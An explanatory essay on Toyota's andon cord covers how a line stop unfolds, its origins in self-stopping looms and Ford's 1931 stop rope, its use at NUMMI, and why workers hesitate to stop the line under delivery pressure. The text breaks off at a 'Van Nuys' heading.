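# The Andon Cord: Stopping the Line at Toyota and Why Workers Hesitate Under Delivery Pressure

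## How a worker stops a Toyota assembly line

The andon cord is a rope that hangs above a Toyota assembly line, within workers' reach. A worker who notices a problem pulls it, which lights a lamp and plays a tune to alert a team leader. If the two of them cannot deal with the problem in time, the line stops. Toyota regards pulling the cord as a duty. John Shook, whom Toyota hired in 1983 to help prepare its joint venture with General Motors in California, recalls the GM colleagues' reaction in MIT Sloan Management Review's *How to Change a Culture*. They asked whether Toyota really intended to give the workers there the right to stop the line, and were told that it intended to give them the obligation to do so.

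Other manufacturers, and later hospitals, adopted versions of the rule, but people in many of these places seldom use it. Explaining why requires knowing what a pull triggers, whom it affects and what is lost. The popular picture of one worker stopping a whole factory is wrong about much of this.

### The production system around the cord

The Toyota Production System, the company's method of organising manufacture, rests on two principles. Just-in-time means making only what is needed, when it is needed and in the amount needed. A car has more than 30,000 parts, and each process keeps only a small stock of finished parts for the next one to draw on. Jidoka, which Toyota loosely translates as "automation with a human touch", means that a machine or a person stops when something abnormal occurs instead of passing on a defect. The idea goes back to a loom that stopped itself when a thread broke.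 Manabe, Heller and Marinov (2026) explain in *Applying the Jidoka concept to white-collar departments* that everyone treats the next process as a customer and sends it nothing defective. Quality then depends much more on the people who do the work than on inspectors at the end.

Just-in-time and jidoka conflict, because jidoka requires stops and, with low stocks, every stop affects work elsewhere. Jon Miller, in *How Many Times Do You Pull the Andon Cord Each Day?*, describes a tension between workers' duty to stop the line and managers' responsibility to keep it running by removing the causes of stops. Toyota was fairly open about the strain. In April 1992 its International Public Affairs Division published a booklet for outsiders, *The Toyota Production System*. Mark Graban, a consultant, reread it for Lean Blog's *What Toyota Said About Their Own Production System in 1992* (2026) and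 found a sidebar in which the company conceded that its employees "don't coast" and that just-in-time production demands continuous vigilance.

Takt time, the time each vehicle spends at one station, sets the pace of the line. A plant calculates it by dividing the day's working time by the number of vehicles customers need per day. James R. Martin, an emeritus professor at the University of South Florida, gives that formula in his study guide to a later edition of the booklet. When demand rises, takt time falls and each worker gets fewer tasks per vehicle. Miller gives a takt time of 55 seconds for Toyota's plant in Kentucky, and The Drive's *Magical Mystery Plant Tour* reports 60 seconds for the first line at the Takaoka plant in Toyota City. Christoph Roser, who writes on the history of manufacturing, timed a much slower 2 minutes 20 seconds per vehicle at the Motomachi plant for AllAboutLean's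 *Evolution of Toyota Assembly Line Layout*.

Within the takt time, the worker follows standardised work, a step-by-step description of the job. Martin lists its three elements as the takt time, the sequence of steps, and the minimum number of workpieces needed for the process to flow smoothly. The description also helps the worker notice problems without an inspector. If the fourth bolt should be in place by second 35 but is on the floor at second 40, the worker knows that something is abnormal.

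An andon (Japanese for "lamp") shows everyone where the trouble is. The Lean Enterprise Institute's *Andon* describes its usual form as an overhead board with rows of numbers for the stations. A station's number lights up when a machine's sensor triggers it or a person pulls the cord. In O'Reilly's *Glossary of Major Terms*, an extract from his book, Taiichi Ohno, the Toyota engineer who did most to build the system, explains that green means normal running, yellow means a worker is calling for help, and red means the line has to stop. Although people still talk of pulling the cord, Gardner Business Media's *Toyota Swaps Factory "Andon Cord" for Wireless Buttons* reports that Toyota has begun to replace it with wireless buttons, which cause less clutter and are easier to move. In AllAboutLean's *Continued Evolution of the Toyota Assembly Line*, Roser found the buttons on the workers' own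 carts.

The team leader, a worker without a regular station who supports a small team, answers the call. Jamie Flinchbaugh describes the usual structure in *Use of a Queueing Model to Design a Lean System*, a teaching case for MIT drawn from his 1998 thesis. Each stretch of line has one group leader, who oversees three or four team leaders, each responsible for six to ten people.

### One pull from start to finish

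Toyota's 1992 booklet describes what happens when a worker pulls the cord, and Graban quotes the passage in Lean Blog's *What Toyota’s 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line*. The sequence below follows that passage and adds details from later descriptions.

1. A worker notices something abnormal. The Kentucky plant tells its people to pull when they cannot keep up with the takt time, when they have a parts or quality problem, or whenever they need the team leader. Suspicion is enough: at Takaoka, Graban reported on Lean Blog, workers should pull even if they only think something may be wrong.

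2. The worker pulls the rope or presses the button. The station's number lights up on the board and a tune plays. The conveyor keeps moving, and so does the vehicle.

3. The team leader checks the board and goes to the station. Toyota promises the worker that this will happen within the job cycle, which Shook puts at about a minute. At Takaoka, Graban saw leaders arrive within seconds.

4. Leader and worker try to solve the problem, or at least to contain it so that it does no further harm. Sometimes the leader only has to help the worker catch up, or confirm that nothing is wrong. If that settles the matter, the leader pulls the cord a second time, the lamp goes back to green, and the line has never stopped.

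5. If the problem remains, the line halts when it reaches the next "fixed position", which the booklet defines as the point at the end of one complete job.

6. Afterwards people look for the cause. In Lean Blog's *Thirty Years Later, “Keep the Line Running” Is Still the Message* (2026), Graban counts this as part of the sequence, since a plant that merely restarts will meet the same problem again.

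The time between the pull and the stop is perhaps 5 to 30 seconds, depending on how far into the cycle the worker pulls the cord. Jeffrey Liker and David Meier give this estimate in their handbook *The Toyota Way Fieldbook*, which Graban draws on in Lean Blog's *No, One Toyota Worker Can’t Stop the Whole Factory* (2026).

Accounts differ on who stops the line. In the booklet, the worker pulls the cord and the line stops at the fixed position without anyone else's consent. Shook says the line stops only after the team leader decides to let it, and Flinchbaugh also gives the leader that decision. These accounts are compatible because the leader can cancel the stop by pulling the cord again, or let it happen by not pulling. Jon Miller explains in *Fixed Position Stop System* that the line still stops if no leader comes. The worker therefore starts a countdown to a stop that someone else must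 deliberately cancel, which gives the worker more power than asking a supervisor for permission would, but less than a kill switch would.

### Why the line runs on

Toyota gives two reasons in the booklet for letting the line continue to the fixed position. The delay gives the supervisor time to solve the problem, and it keeps the stations synchronized if the line stops.

Waiting until the end of the cycle to stop the line keeps workers in step. Dozens of people work on the same moving conveyor, each partway through a different job. If the line stopped the moment someone pulled the cord, it would interrupt all of them mid-task. A worker who had tightened two of four bolts would have to remember that when the line moved again. Martin's guide and the Lean Enterprise Institute both warn that such interruptions cause mistakes, so an instant stop for one defect could produce several new ones further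 along. At the end of the cycle, everyone has just finished a job or is about to begin one. Miller points out that breaks also work better at that point, since nobody has to return to a half-done bolt sequence after lunch.

Restarting the line also takes time. Liker and Meier compare it to a queue of cars at a traffic light that turns green, which do not all move off together. If the leader solves the problem within the cycle, the line avoids this delay. But when people are in danger, Miller advises stopping the line at once, wherever the vehicle is.

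A pull does not always stop the line, though Toyota's own publicity has helped to spread the belief that it does. Toyota UK's *Andon* says that a pull "automatically halts production". When a reader asked how this squared with the Kentucky plant's statement that the andon is "more of an alert system", the company replied that both were essentially correct, explaining that the pull alerts the team leader and the line stops if the problem is not resolved in the time available. Toyota's virtual factory tour also omits the interval between the alert and the stop. In the tour, a worker presses a call button and work does not resume until someone has resolved the problem.

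Graban wrote on Lean Blog that during his 2012 visit to Takaoka, workers pulled the cords almost constantly and he saw the line stop once. On a visit some years later, described in Lean Blog's *Toyota's Takaoka #2 Line* (2019), he counted at least three pulls while standing in one area, and a team leader resolved one of them immediately, without a stop. These are one man's impressions from guided tours, not systematic counts, but they agree with Toyota's more exact descriptions of the design.

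### The price of answering

Help can come within a minute of a signal only if people are free to respond. Graban learned that Takaoka had an average of one team leader for every eight workers. He put this at 14% of the labour, but one leader among nine people is 11%. At that ratio, a workforce of 2,000, roughly the size Shook mentions for the California plant, would need 250 team leaders. Team leaders also work between calls, though an accountant who looks only at who is fitting parts would class them as overhead. Graban counts longer-term work as part of their response, such as changing a tool so that people drop fewer bolts.

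Liker and Meier advise against introducing line stops until this support exists and the process is reasonably stable. On an unstable line without that support, calls overwhelm whoever is supposed to answer them. The claim that fast help also makes workers willing to pull the cord needs separate evidence.

### How far a stop spreads

All the stations on a conveyor stop together. The next conveyor downstream can keep running until it uses up the vehicles waiting between the two, and the one upstream can keep running until there is no room for more vehicles ahead of it. With no vehicles in between, both stop almost at once, and there is soon no reason to make parts for them. American plants traditionally protected themselves by keeping large inventories between operations. One reason, according to a consultant at Strategos who toured Toyota's Kamigo engine plant, was that the machines of the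 time were unreliable, so one breakdown could quickly have stopped the entire plant if operations had been closely linked.

Toyota lost most of the protection its stocks gave when it cut them, but it put small buffers back at chosen points, so a cord pull does not stop the whole factory unless the problem lasts. Roser writes in AllAboutLean that Toyota's older assembly plants had three or four lines of about 300 metres each. The Kyushu plant of 1992 had eleven shorter segments with small buffers between them, and by 2014 Motomachi had eight. A stop at Motomachi then halted about fourteen workers and reached other segments only if it lasted longer than four or five cycles. At the pace Roser timed, that is between nine and twelve minutes, which is consistent with Liker and Meier's figure of about ten minutes for Toyota's buffers in total.

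Roser names workers' feelings as a major reason for the change. Stopping a long line inconveniences many people, most of them strangers to the worker who stopped it, so workers felt guilty and hesitated to pull the cord. *Building Plants in Kyushu, Hokkaido, and Tohoku*, part of Toyota's company history, reports that shorter segments staffed by groups of about twenty people, each checking its own work before handing it on, had nearly 80% fewer defects than conventional long lines and were 10% more productive. These are Toyota's own figures, and the segments should not get credit for the whole improvement, because the plant was also new and took a different approach to automation.

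Buffers also take up floor space and conveyor, lengthen the time a vehicle spends in the plant, and make problems harder to trace, all of which just-in-time is supposed to prevent. Flinchbaugh works through the trade-off for an imaginary factory with 33 stations per segment and room for 15 vehicles in each buffer, which is more than Liker and Meier describe. Even so, he expects the last segment to run out of vehicles 8% of the time. Demand in his example is 480 vehicles over two eight-hour shifts, or one every 120 seconds, but he runs the final segment at 103 seconds per vehicle to leave a margin for stops and other losses. A plant that sets its conveyor exactly to demand has no such margin and must make up every lost minute in overtime.

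### A stop against a passed-on defect

Suppose the takt time is 55 seconds and a segment has 30 workers. At second 30, one of them finds that a plastic clip will not seat properly and pulls the cord, which leaves 25 seconds for help. If the team leader arrives in 10 seconds and finds a good clip in the remaining 15, the pull takes a little of the leader's time, but the line loses no production.

If they fail and the line stops at the fixed position for one minute, the plant loses about one vehicle (60 seconds divided by 55 seconds per vehicle) and half an hour of labour, because 30 people each wait a minute.

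The worker could also have said nothing and let the car go. If the whole box of clips is bad, every vehicle will have the same fault until somebody further down the line notices. At this pace, 20 vehicles could have it after only about 18 minutes. If each needs half an hour of repair, fixing them all takes 10 hours of labour, and any faulty car that inspection misses will reach a customer.

The comparison does not always favour stopping. If only one clip had been bad, the repair would have taken half an hour of labour, the same amount that the one-minute stop wasted, and the plant would not have lost a vehicle's worth of production. Toyota seems to accept this in practice. Brad Schmidt, the guide on Graban's 2012 tour, explained that workers can fix some faults at the end of the line, such as a problem with a steering wheel, but cannot reach others by then, such as a wiring harness deep inside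 the body. Graban concluded on Lean Blog that Toyota does not treat the rule of never passing on a defect as absolute. Schmidt also said, using round numbers rather than measurements, that Toyota's leaders may have to choose between losing $1 million now by stopping and $10 million later by carrying on.

In the example, the decision depends on whether the fault will repeat and whether anyone can still reach it later. The worker usually knows neither at second 30. But pulling the cord brings a second person to look at the clip while the car is still at the station, and it leaves another 25 seconds to decide whether to make a costly stop.

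## Where the stop cord came from

The usual history of the stop cord starts with a weaving machine. Lean Blog's *Where Was Toyota’s First Andon Cord?* begins in 1896, when the inventor Sakichi Toyoda built a power loom that stopped when a thread broke. A loom without such a device goes on weaving flawed cloth until somebody notices. With the Type G automatic loom of 1924, one person could mind several machines, because each stopped itself when certain things went wrong. Lean Blog also credits Sakichi with the Type G, but a heading in Toyota's 75-year history, *Part 1. Taking on the Automotive Business*, credits the automatic loom to his son Kiichiro, who founded the car company.

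The looms are the most certain part of the story. The claim that the line stops in Toyota's car plants descend from them is credible, but it rests mostly on the memory of Taiichi Ohno, who introduced the stops. Miller, in *Gemba Keiei Chapter 22*, summarises a chapter of Ohno's *Workplace Management* in which he recalls his schooldays near Kariya, the home of Toyota's loom works. A textile manufacturing teacher there taught him that jidoka meant a machine with an automatic stop device, a definition Ohno doubted any other school taught. The business historian Michael Cusumano, in *Manufacturing Innovation*, adds that Ohno worked for a maker of loom machinery before he joined the car company in 1943, with no experience of automobiles.

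Self-stopping machines also saved labour. Toyota's (1973) handbook for teaching suppliers describes a machine that takes over nine-tenths of one person's work. The remaining tenth is often just watching for trouble, but the company still has to pay a whole person to do it, so the machine saves no wages. If the machine can detect trouble and stop itself, that person can do other work. Workers in Toyota's engine machining shop ran one machine each until 1947, when they began to run two. According to Cusumano, they ran three or four from 1949 and an average of five by 1963. He says they originally took on more machines because demand was too weak to keep every machine busy.

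People do most of the work on an assembly line, and sensors cannot easily catch mistakes in manual tasks such as installing a dashboard. According to Miller, Ohno's solution was to have the operators stop the line themselves. The worker took the place of the loom's stop device. This created a new problem, because a worker, unlike the device, can notice a fault and decide not to stop.

### Ford's cord of 1931

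Ford had a stop cord before Toyota did. Edwin Norwood described the company's River Rouge plant in Dearborn, Michigan, in *Ford men and methods* (1931), and Baudin (2013) reprints the relevant passages at length in *Stop ropes and Andons at Ford’s River Rouge Plant in 1931*.

Norwood begins by describing a control room on a balcony of the Motors Building, with glass on three sides, where an operator and a "trouble mechanic" watch a board of signal lights. A worker below stops a conveyor by throwing a switch or pulling an overhead cord like the one bus passengers pulled to signal the driver. A bell rings in the control room, and the number and position of a green light show where the trouble is. The operator silences the bell and watches the clock. If the worker or a foreman clears the trouble within two minutes, he sends an "all's well" signal and the light goes out. The operator then sounds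 a siren to warn everyone that the line is about to move, and restarts it. If the trouble lasts longer than two minutes, the mechanic goes to investigate. In both cases, the operator records the place and length of the stop.

Norwood also states that any workman was free to halt his line, and that "he is expected to do so". Toyota's American partners were startled to hear the same thing more than fifty years later.

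Ford's equipment was close to Toyota's, as Baudin shows by setting Norwood's text beside pictures from Toyota's Kentucky plant, but its purpose was different. Norwood's workman stops the line to avoid an accident, because material is arriving too fast for him to handle, or because something has jammed. Norwood does not mention defects. The Ford cord also wasn't mainly a call for help, since the conveyor had already stopped by the time the light came on, and nobody set out for the spot until two minutes had passed. At Toyota, the cord first calls for help, and the line stops only if that help doesn't solve the problem.

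Norwood is a very good source on the equipment and the official rule because he was writing while the system was in use. He is weaker on what happened in practice, since he doesn't say how many stops there were or how foremen treated the men who caused them. The control-room records would have shown the number of stops.

### Did Toyota copy it?

Toyota certainly studied Ford. Eiji Toyoda, who later became Toyota's president, visited Ford's American operations in 1950, including River Rouge. Another executive, Shoichi Saito, trained at River Rouge later that year and then helped introduce a suggestion scheme at Toyota openly based on Ford's. Lean Blog describes both visits and reports that John Shook saw a copy of Norwood's book in a Toyota library. Nobody has established when Toyota acquired the book, who read it, or whether the Ford cords were still in use in 1950.

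Cusumano gives some reason for doubt. He finds that Toyota, unlike Nissan, deliberately avoided copying foreign production techniques, and that Ohno had no particular liking for American methods. But this doesn't settle the matter, because Ohno was willing to borrow an idea that suited him. Cusumano reports in the same article that a Japanese newspaper report on American aircraft factories and supermarkets gave Ohno the idea of having each process fetch parts from the one before it.

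The dates make it harder to tell whether Toyota got the idea from Ford. Cusumano puts Toyota's first indicator lights in 1950, the year of the visits, so they may have been installed before either man came home. Line-stop buttons followed in 1955, late enough for the idea to have come from Ford. Toyota's use of buttons is slight evidence against direct copying from a plant with overhead cords, although Ford also had switches. Ford's influence is plausible, particularly on the line stop, but no document or witness so far connects the two systems.

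### The first andon

Takehiko Harada, whose *Management Lessons from Taiichi Ohno* Lean Blog quotes, places Toyota's first andon on the engine machining line of the Honsha plant. This was the company's original car factory, completed in November 1938 according to Toyota Times' *Making Cars with Japanese Ideas and Skills*. At the time of the first andon it was probably still called Koromo, since Toyota renamed it in 1959. (Lean Blog has 1960, but the company's own date seems the safer one.)

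Harada describes the first andon as having a call button instead of a cord. A worker who expected to run out of time pushed the button, and the yellow light, the red light and the delayed stop followed much as they do today. Toyota soon extended the system to automated machining lines, which it divided into sections. When a part failed to move through a section as expected, the machine turned on the yellow light automatically.

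The date needs some untangling. Lean Blog cites a timeline by Art Smalley that puts the first andon lights in 1957 and gives Cusumano as its source. In *Manufacturing Innovation*, though, Cusumano has three separate steps:

- In 1950, indicator lights on the engine lines alerted supervisors to problems.
- In 1955, line-stop buttons on the assembly lines gave workers authority to halt production for defects or other trouble.
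- In 1957, Toyota put indicator lights on all its production lines, so that supervisors outside the machining shop could see problems too.

In this chronology, the first lights appeared in 1950 and spread in 1957. The earlier date also fits Harada's account, since both accounts start with engines, but the match is imperfect because Harada's andon already stops the line, while Cusumano's 1950 lights only called a supervisor. The authority to stop came in 1955, on different lines. Harada may be describing the system after it had matured.

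This chronology is less certain than a list of dates makes it look. Cusumano drew it mainly from Ohno's 1978 book, his own 1983 interview with Ohno and a 1967 company history, so much of it depends on Ohno's memory of events decades earlier. Better records may not exist. Mark Warren, who edited the English edition of Toyota's handbook, writes in his introduction that Ohno had resisted putting anything about the production system in writing.

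The date of the first cord is unknown. Manabe and colleagues cite Ohno's 1978 book as describing assembly lines that an operator could stop with a button or a cord, which suggests Toyota had cords by then.

### What Ohno wanted from a stop

Ohno had made faults easier to catch before he gave assembly workers a stop button. Cusumano reports that in 1949 Ohno asked production workers to inspect their own work and Toyota stopped stockpiling engines between processes. Workers who inspect their own parts find faults while they can still do something about them, and without a stockpile, a defective engine soon reaches the worker who needs to use it.

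Stopping the line keeps a defect from moving down it, but on Miller's reading of *Workplace Management*, Ohno also wanted stops to make problems visible to the people who could remove them. The managers' first job was to teach workers when to stop and to make stopping easy. Workers would then stop often, and the stops would be painful enough to make managers and engineers think hard about their causes. As they removed those causes, workers would have fewer reasons to stop.

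Ohno told workers at the Motomachi assembly plant to shut the machines off if they felt tired. Tiredness is not a defect, but if it stopped the line, the supervisor would have to find out what was tiring people and change the job. The president of one company that Ohno advised complained that Ohno taught them only how to stop making things and never how to make them.

Ohno's argument depends on managers bearing the consequences of a stop and responding by improving the process. They could also respond by making it unpleasant for workers to stop the line, which would be quicker and would look the same in the production figures. Miller explains that Ohno meant to remove the reasons for stopping, not to prevent workers from stopping when they should. Ohno was evidently aware of the danger, since he ends his glossary entry on the andon, in the extract published by O'Reilly, by telling readers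 that workers should not be afraid to stop the line. These passages are good evidence of what he intended, but they don't show how many people at Motomachi ever shut anything off because they were tired.

According to Cusumano, Japanese car makers, again led by Ohno, undercut the industrial unions after the war, set up company unions and dismissed large numbers of people. They then offered "lifetime" employment to selected groups in return for cooperation. A worker in one of those groups who was given a stop button could reasonably expect to keep his job, but he had little independent protection if his supervisor resented a stop. Cusumano does not discuss which of the two mattered more to workers when they decided whether to press the button.

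Ohno took the practice to other companies in the Toyota group. Miller writes that stop buttons were among the first things he had Daihatsu and Hino install, and that the next step was to make their lines stop automatically. This was probably in the late 1960s or soon after, since Cusumano writes that Toyota began teaching both firms its production system then. Even so, Ohno considered such lines rare, both in Japan and abroad. The cord reached the United States in the 1980s with the joint venture in California.

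### From cords back to buttons

In 2014 the trade paper Automotive News reported that Toyota was replacing its cords with yellow call buttons at waist height. But Toyota had used buttons on assembly lines since 1955, if Cusumano is right, and its 1992 booklet, as quoted by Lean Blog, allowed for either a rope or a button.

The change was also gradual. Lean Blog's *Toyota Andon Cords and Buttons* describes Mark Graban's visit to a plant in Japan that November. Some assembly areas had buttons on their rolling tool carts, while final assembly still had cords. Pressing a button brought the same response as pulling a cord.

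Some readers of that post thought the new buttons were a mistake. One, who seemed to have inside knowledge of Toyota's plants, objected that a worker can reach a cord anywhere along his stretch of the line but may have to walk to a button. That is a fair objection when a job has a 55-second cycle, though putting the button on a cart that travels with the worker partly addresses it.

Another reader, who said he had worked at Ford, described a more important change. Since 2009, he wrote, Ford's version of the system had used two buttons, a white one to call the team leader and a red one to stop the line if the leader could not solve the problem. Graban suspected that a separate red button would discourage stops. If the reader's description is correct, Ford copied the signal but reversed the default, because Toyota's line stops unless somebody cancels the call, while Ford's keeps running unless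 somebody takes a second, more conspicuous step. The account is one former employee's comment on a blog, however, and Ford's plants may have differed.

### Jidoka in the office

Since 2007 Toyota has tried to apply jidoka to employees who don't work on a production line. Manabe and colleagues trace the effort to the Tsutsumi plant, where in 1997 senior manager Shinichi Sasaki was trying to stop rain from leaking into cars. The plant tested finished cars for leaks by spraying them with water, but the test came more than a day after assembly, and a leak could have dozens of causes. Some cars passed the test but later leaked through pinholes left by welding.

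Sasaki moved the check to immediately after welding, when workers compared the marks on the body with a five-step scale. Completely white marks meant no pinholes, black marks needed attention, and a pinhole had to be fixed at once. The plant and its partners revised about 800 processes and 2,000 items, and leaks in cars already sold fell to a twentieth of their former level. The leak figure comes from Sasaki, who led the project, but the drop is large and dealers could easily count leaks.

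Toyota extended the method to other factory departments and to the office functions connected with them. Many lines reached zero defects within their own processes, but the company's total number of recalls did not noticeably fall. Manabe and colleagues blame the growing complexity of cars, which caused faults where one group's work met another's, and differences in staff's assumptions and communication, which led people to skip tasks or pass on know-how incompletely. Even a worker who does his own job perfectly will build a bad car if its specifications are bad. In January 2007 Toyota therefore set up a department, reporting directly to the president, to bring the method to all its office staff. The company calls it *ji koutei kanketsu*, or "completing your own process".

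An office worker following the method divides a job into pieces small enough to contain a single decision. Before starting a piece, she checks that she has the information, tools, instructions, skills and notes on past failures it requires. When she finishes, she hands the result on only if it meets criteria agreed in advance. An engineer, for example, would not release a drawing until its documentation was complete and somebody had confirmed its cost assumptions. If the results are still poor, Toyota advises managers to treat the starting conditions as inadequate and rearrange the work.

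The method suits routine work better than creative work. On a production line, people need to solve problems creatively only when something abnormal happens, but much office work requires it all the time, so it is difficult to define an abnormal result in advance. Manabe and colleagues also warn that staff may come to see the checks as a burden and drop them before they bring any benefit. They found that the method needs committed managers and enough trust for people to disagree openly with their superiors.

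The evidence that the method works in offices is weak. The lead author did the fieldwork in 2011 and 2012, and his 45 hours of interviews at Toyota were with people whose job was to promote the method. The paper lists eight benefits, from better quality to stronger motivation, but does not measure them, and its authors call for further research to confirm the causes and effects. They also do not report whether recalls, the reason for the campaign, fell after 2007.

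## American auto plants and the stop cord in the 1980s

Toyota brought its stop cord to the United States at a plant in Fremont, California, where General Motors had not let workers stop the line. GM closed the plant in 1982. It reopened in 1984 as New United Motor Manufacturing, Inc. (NUMMI), a joint venture of the two companies, with many of the same workers and much better results. GM then tried to copy the method at its plant in Van Nuys, Los Angeles, and largely failed. Participants and reporters still disagree about why.

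Some accounts of these plants date from the time and others from decades later. Los Angeles reporters covered Van Nuys from 1986, and in early 1990 the Los Angeles Times' *State's Two Car Plants* compared it with NUMMI. Adler (1992), in *The 'Learning Bureaucracy'*, drew on interviews with NUMMI's managers, workers and union officials that he began after a first visit in 1987. Wilms, Hardcastle and Zell (1994), in *Cultural Transformation at NUMMI*, had the closest view, since their team of five from UCLA worked on the assembly line for four months from October 1989. John Shook's recollections appeared in 2010, about 25 years after the start-up. Frank Langfitt interviewed workers and managers at every level for a radio documentary released the same year, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *RIP NUMMI & Elevator Pitches*.

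Most of what these sources report about working at GM Fremont comes from memory. The witnesses described the plant after it had closed, usually while comparing it with a job they preferred.

### The rule before NUMMI

Gus Billy, a veteran union leader, told Wilms and colleagues that at GM "you just didn't stop the line". Only the superintendent had that authority, and he would come down hard on anybody else who used it. Another former GM worker remembered finding a bolt missing and calling his supervisor, who asked whether he was planning to buy the car and told him to move it along. Adler, Goldoftas and Levine (1997) write in *Stability and Change at NUMMI* that traditional GM factories did not permit workers to stop the assembly line.

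GM dealt with many faults after the parts had been made. Bill Borton, who managed NUMMI's stamping department, told Adler that a typical American plant had a special group to repair faulty parts. GM also designed its plants to hold several weeks' stock, so a bad part might sit for a long time before anyone tried to use it. Ted Holman, who had worked at Fremont, recalled people rushing to build up a pile of finished parts so that they could stop for a cigarette. By his rough estimate, half of the parts lying around were defective.

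GM, Ford and Chrysler, the "Big Three", had not all changed by the mid-1990s. In early 1995 Shook watched a worker at a Big Three plant near Detroit fit the wrong part while an automated process was out of order. The car moved on before the worker could correct the mistake. He had no cord and no team leader nearby, only a red button about 30 paces away that would have stopped the entire line at once, and he did nothing. Shook supposed in MIT Sloan Management Review that the man would not have liked the kind of help he would get by pressing the button.

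Workers at that plant had a physical means of stopping the line, but it was much harder to use than Toyota's. A worker had to leave his station to use it, and he could not call for help without halting everyone else. Shook's account is firsthand, but it covers a single incident that he described 15 years later, and he inferred the man's fear.

These accounts support the claim that a worker could get into trouble for stopping the line without a very good reason. They do not show how often this happened, because none of them counts warnings or dismissals. Norwood wrote in 1931 that Ford expected any workman to halt his line when he had to. None of the NUMMI accounts explains what became of that expectation, or whether Ford's foremen had ever honoured it.

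### From GM Fremont to NUMMI

Fremont had a poor record even by GM's standards. The plant employed 6,800 hourly workers at its peak in 1978. Strikes and mass sick calls shut it down four times in its 19 years, and on a normal day between a fifth and a quarter of the workforce was absent. Its quality was among the worst in the company.

Sources disagree about how many grievances, or formal union complaints under the contract, were outstanding when the plant closed. Adler gives more than 700, and Wilms and colleagues give more than 6,000. Adler and colleagues report that about 50 were filed every two weeks. At that rate, 700 grievances would equal roughly six months of filings and 6,000 more than four years, so the lower figure is easier to believe, although the backlog could have reached 6,000 if the plant settled almost none.

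GM laid off 5,700 people when it closed Fremont. Toyota would have preferred to operate without their union, the United Auto Workers (UAW), but GM offered no other site and feared how the union would react elsewhere. In September 1983 the companies' joint venture agreed to recognise the UAW and to hire a majority of its workers from those laid off. The union accepted Toyota's production system and gave up seniority as a basis for hiring, and more than 80 production job classes became one.

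NUMMI sent out about 5,000 applications and got about 3,000 back. Managers and union officials assessed applicants together over three days. In 20 months they hired 2,200 hourly workers, about 85% of them from the old plant, including its whole union leadership and known militants among them. According to Bill Childs, the head of personnel, the company rejected only 300 people outright.

About 1,870 of NUMMI's 2,200 workers, or 85 per cent, had been laid off by GM. They made up only about a third of those GM had laid off, so Shook's claim that NUMMI did it all with "the exact same workers" is not quite right. Some 2,500 others had taken jobs at GM plants in other states. Still, the workers NUMMI hired were not a hand-picked elite, and management changed far more than the workforce did. NUMMI recruited its American managers from Ford, Chrysler and other GM plants, and Toyota added more than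 30 managers and coordinators.

The first 30 trainees left in June 1984 for Takaoka, the plant on which NUMMI was modelled. About 450 team leaders and group leaders trained there for three weeks, partly in the classroom and partly on the line. Wilms and colleagues put the total at 600 employees and the cost at more than $3 million, and add that 400 Japanese trainers travelled to California. When Shook's colleagues asked the trainees what they most wanted to take home, they invariably named the habit of solving a problem without looking for someone to blame. But many trainees had not practised the jobs they would be doing in California, and Bob Silva, a team leader in the union's opposition group, the People's Caucus, suspected that Toyota mainly wanted them to see how hard the Japanese worked, so that they would complain less later.

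Toyota probably shared some of GM's worry about the cord before it settled on calling a stop an obligation. Kan Higashi, NUMMI's second president, told Adler and colleagues that Toyota's side had "heavy arguments" about the cord and wondered whether workers would pull it just to get a rest. In Shook's story, Toyota answers GM's doubts by calling a stop an obligation, and he writes that for Toyota installing the cord "was no decision at all". But Higashi was better placed to know what senior managers said to one another, and he had little reason to invent doubts that did his company no credit.

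### The results, and who claims them

Shook makes the strongest claims, writing that absenteeism fell immediately to 2% and that Fremont's quality went from GM's worst to its best within a year. Other sources broadly agree, though their numbers differ.

| Measure | GM Fremont | NUMMI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absence | Over 20% | 2% | MIT Sloan Management Review |
| Absence | About 25% | 2.5% on average in the first four years | Adler |
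| Absence | Not given | 6% in early 1990 | Los Angeles Times |
| Grievances filed | Not given | About 30 in the first four years | Adler |
| Grievances filed | About 50 every two weeks | About 50 a year at first | Adler and colleagues |
| Labour per car | 43.1 hours (1978) | 20.8 hours (1986) | Adler |
| *Consumer Reports* reliability score | 2.6 to 3.0 | 3.6 to 3.8 | Adler |

The absence figures may not be comparable, because the lower ones exclude scheduled holidays and the newspaper does not define its 6%. By any of these figures, far more people came to work than before.

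The quality claim is stronger because some of the measurements came from customers and outside firms. J.D. Power, a market research company, counted the problems that owners reported in their first 90 days of ownership. NUMMI's cars had 117 problems per 100 vehicles in 1989, against an industry average of 151. The figure rose to 145 in 1990, slightly worse than average, when the plant introduced a new model with several new suppliers. It returned to 117 the next year. Adler writes that the plant rose to the top category of GM's audits during its first two years, a little more slowly than Shook describes.

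None of this isolates the effect of the cord. NUMMI changed its managers, hiring, training, pay structure and production system all at once. Its car was also easier to build, because the Chevrolet Nova was a renamed Toyota Corolla and Takaoka had already worked out most of the design's problems. Adler argues that the design cannot fully explain NUMMI's performance, because NUMMI came close to matching Takaoka. But both plants used the same design and the same production system, so comparing them doesn't show how much each factor contributed.

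### Who was reluctant to stop the line

"Worker resistance" could mean that workers would not pull the cord. Wilms and colleagues found some of this at NUMMI years after the start-up. Some workers still avoided stopping the line out of old habit, and others worried that the company might punish them or discipline their supervisors. Others pulled the cord to get the team leader's attention, then pulled it again to keep the line running. The researchers count this last group as avoiding stops, but in Toyota's design a second pull is the correct response once the problem is under control, so it is avoidance only if the fault is still there.

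Managers told the researchers that they wanted workers to stop the line. Each group was supposed to cause a few minutes of downtime a day, and one manager said that when he saw none, he knew his people were "sending junk through". Gary Convis, who ran manufacturing, estimated that the line stopped for a total of about half an hour per shift.

Silva, however, told Adler he had seen group leaders, the first level of management, begin running over to pull the cord again and restart the line, sometimes without asking what was wrong. He guessed that higher-level managers were working out who caused the downtime and pressuring the group leaders. Silva was a critic of the company, and Adler's later interviews suggested that the problem had been temporary. But Mike Mulleague, the assembly manager, told the UCLA team that under pressure half the people in the plant, including him, went back to pushing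 cars out of the door.

The workers who feared punishment may therefore have been judging their current supervisors as well as remembering their old ones. Interviews cannot easily separate these two sources of fear, because seeing a leader cancel a pull without looking at the car can make a worker cautious even without memories of GM.

### Van Nuys

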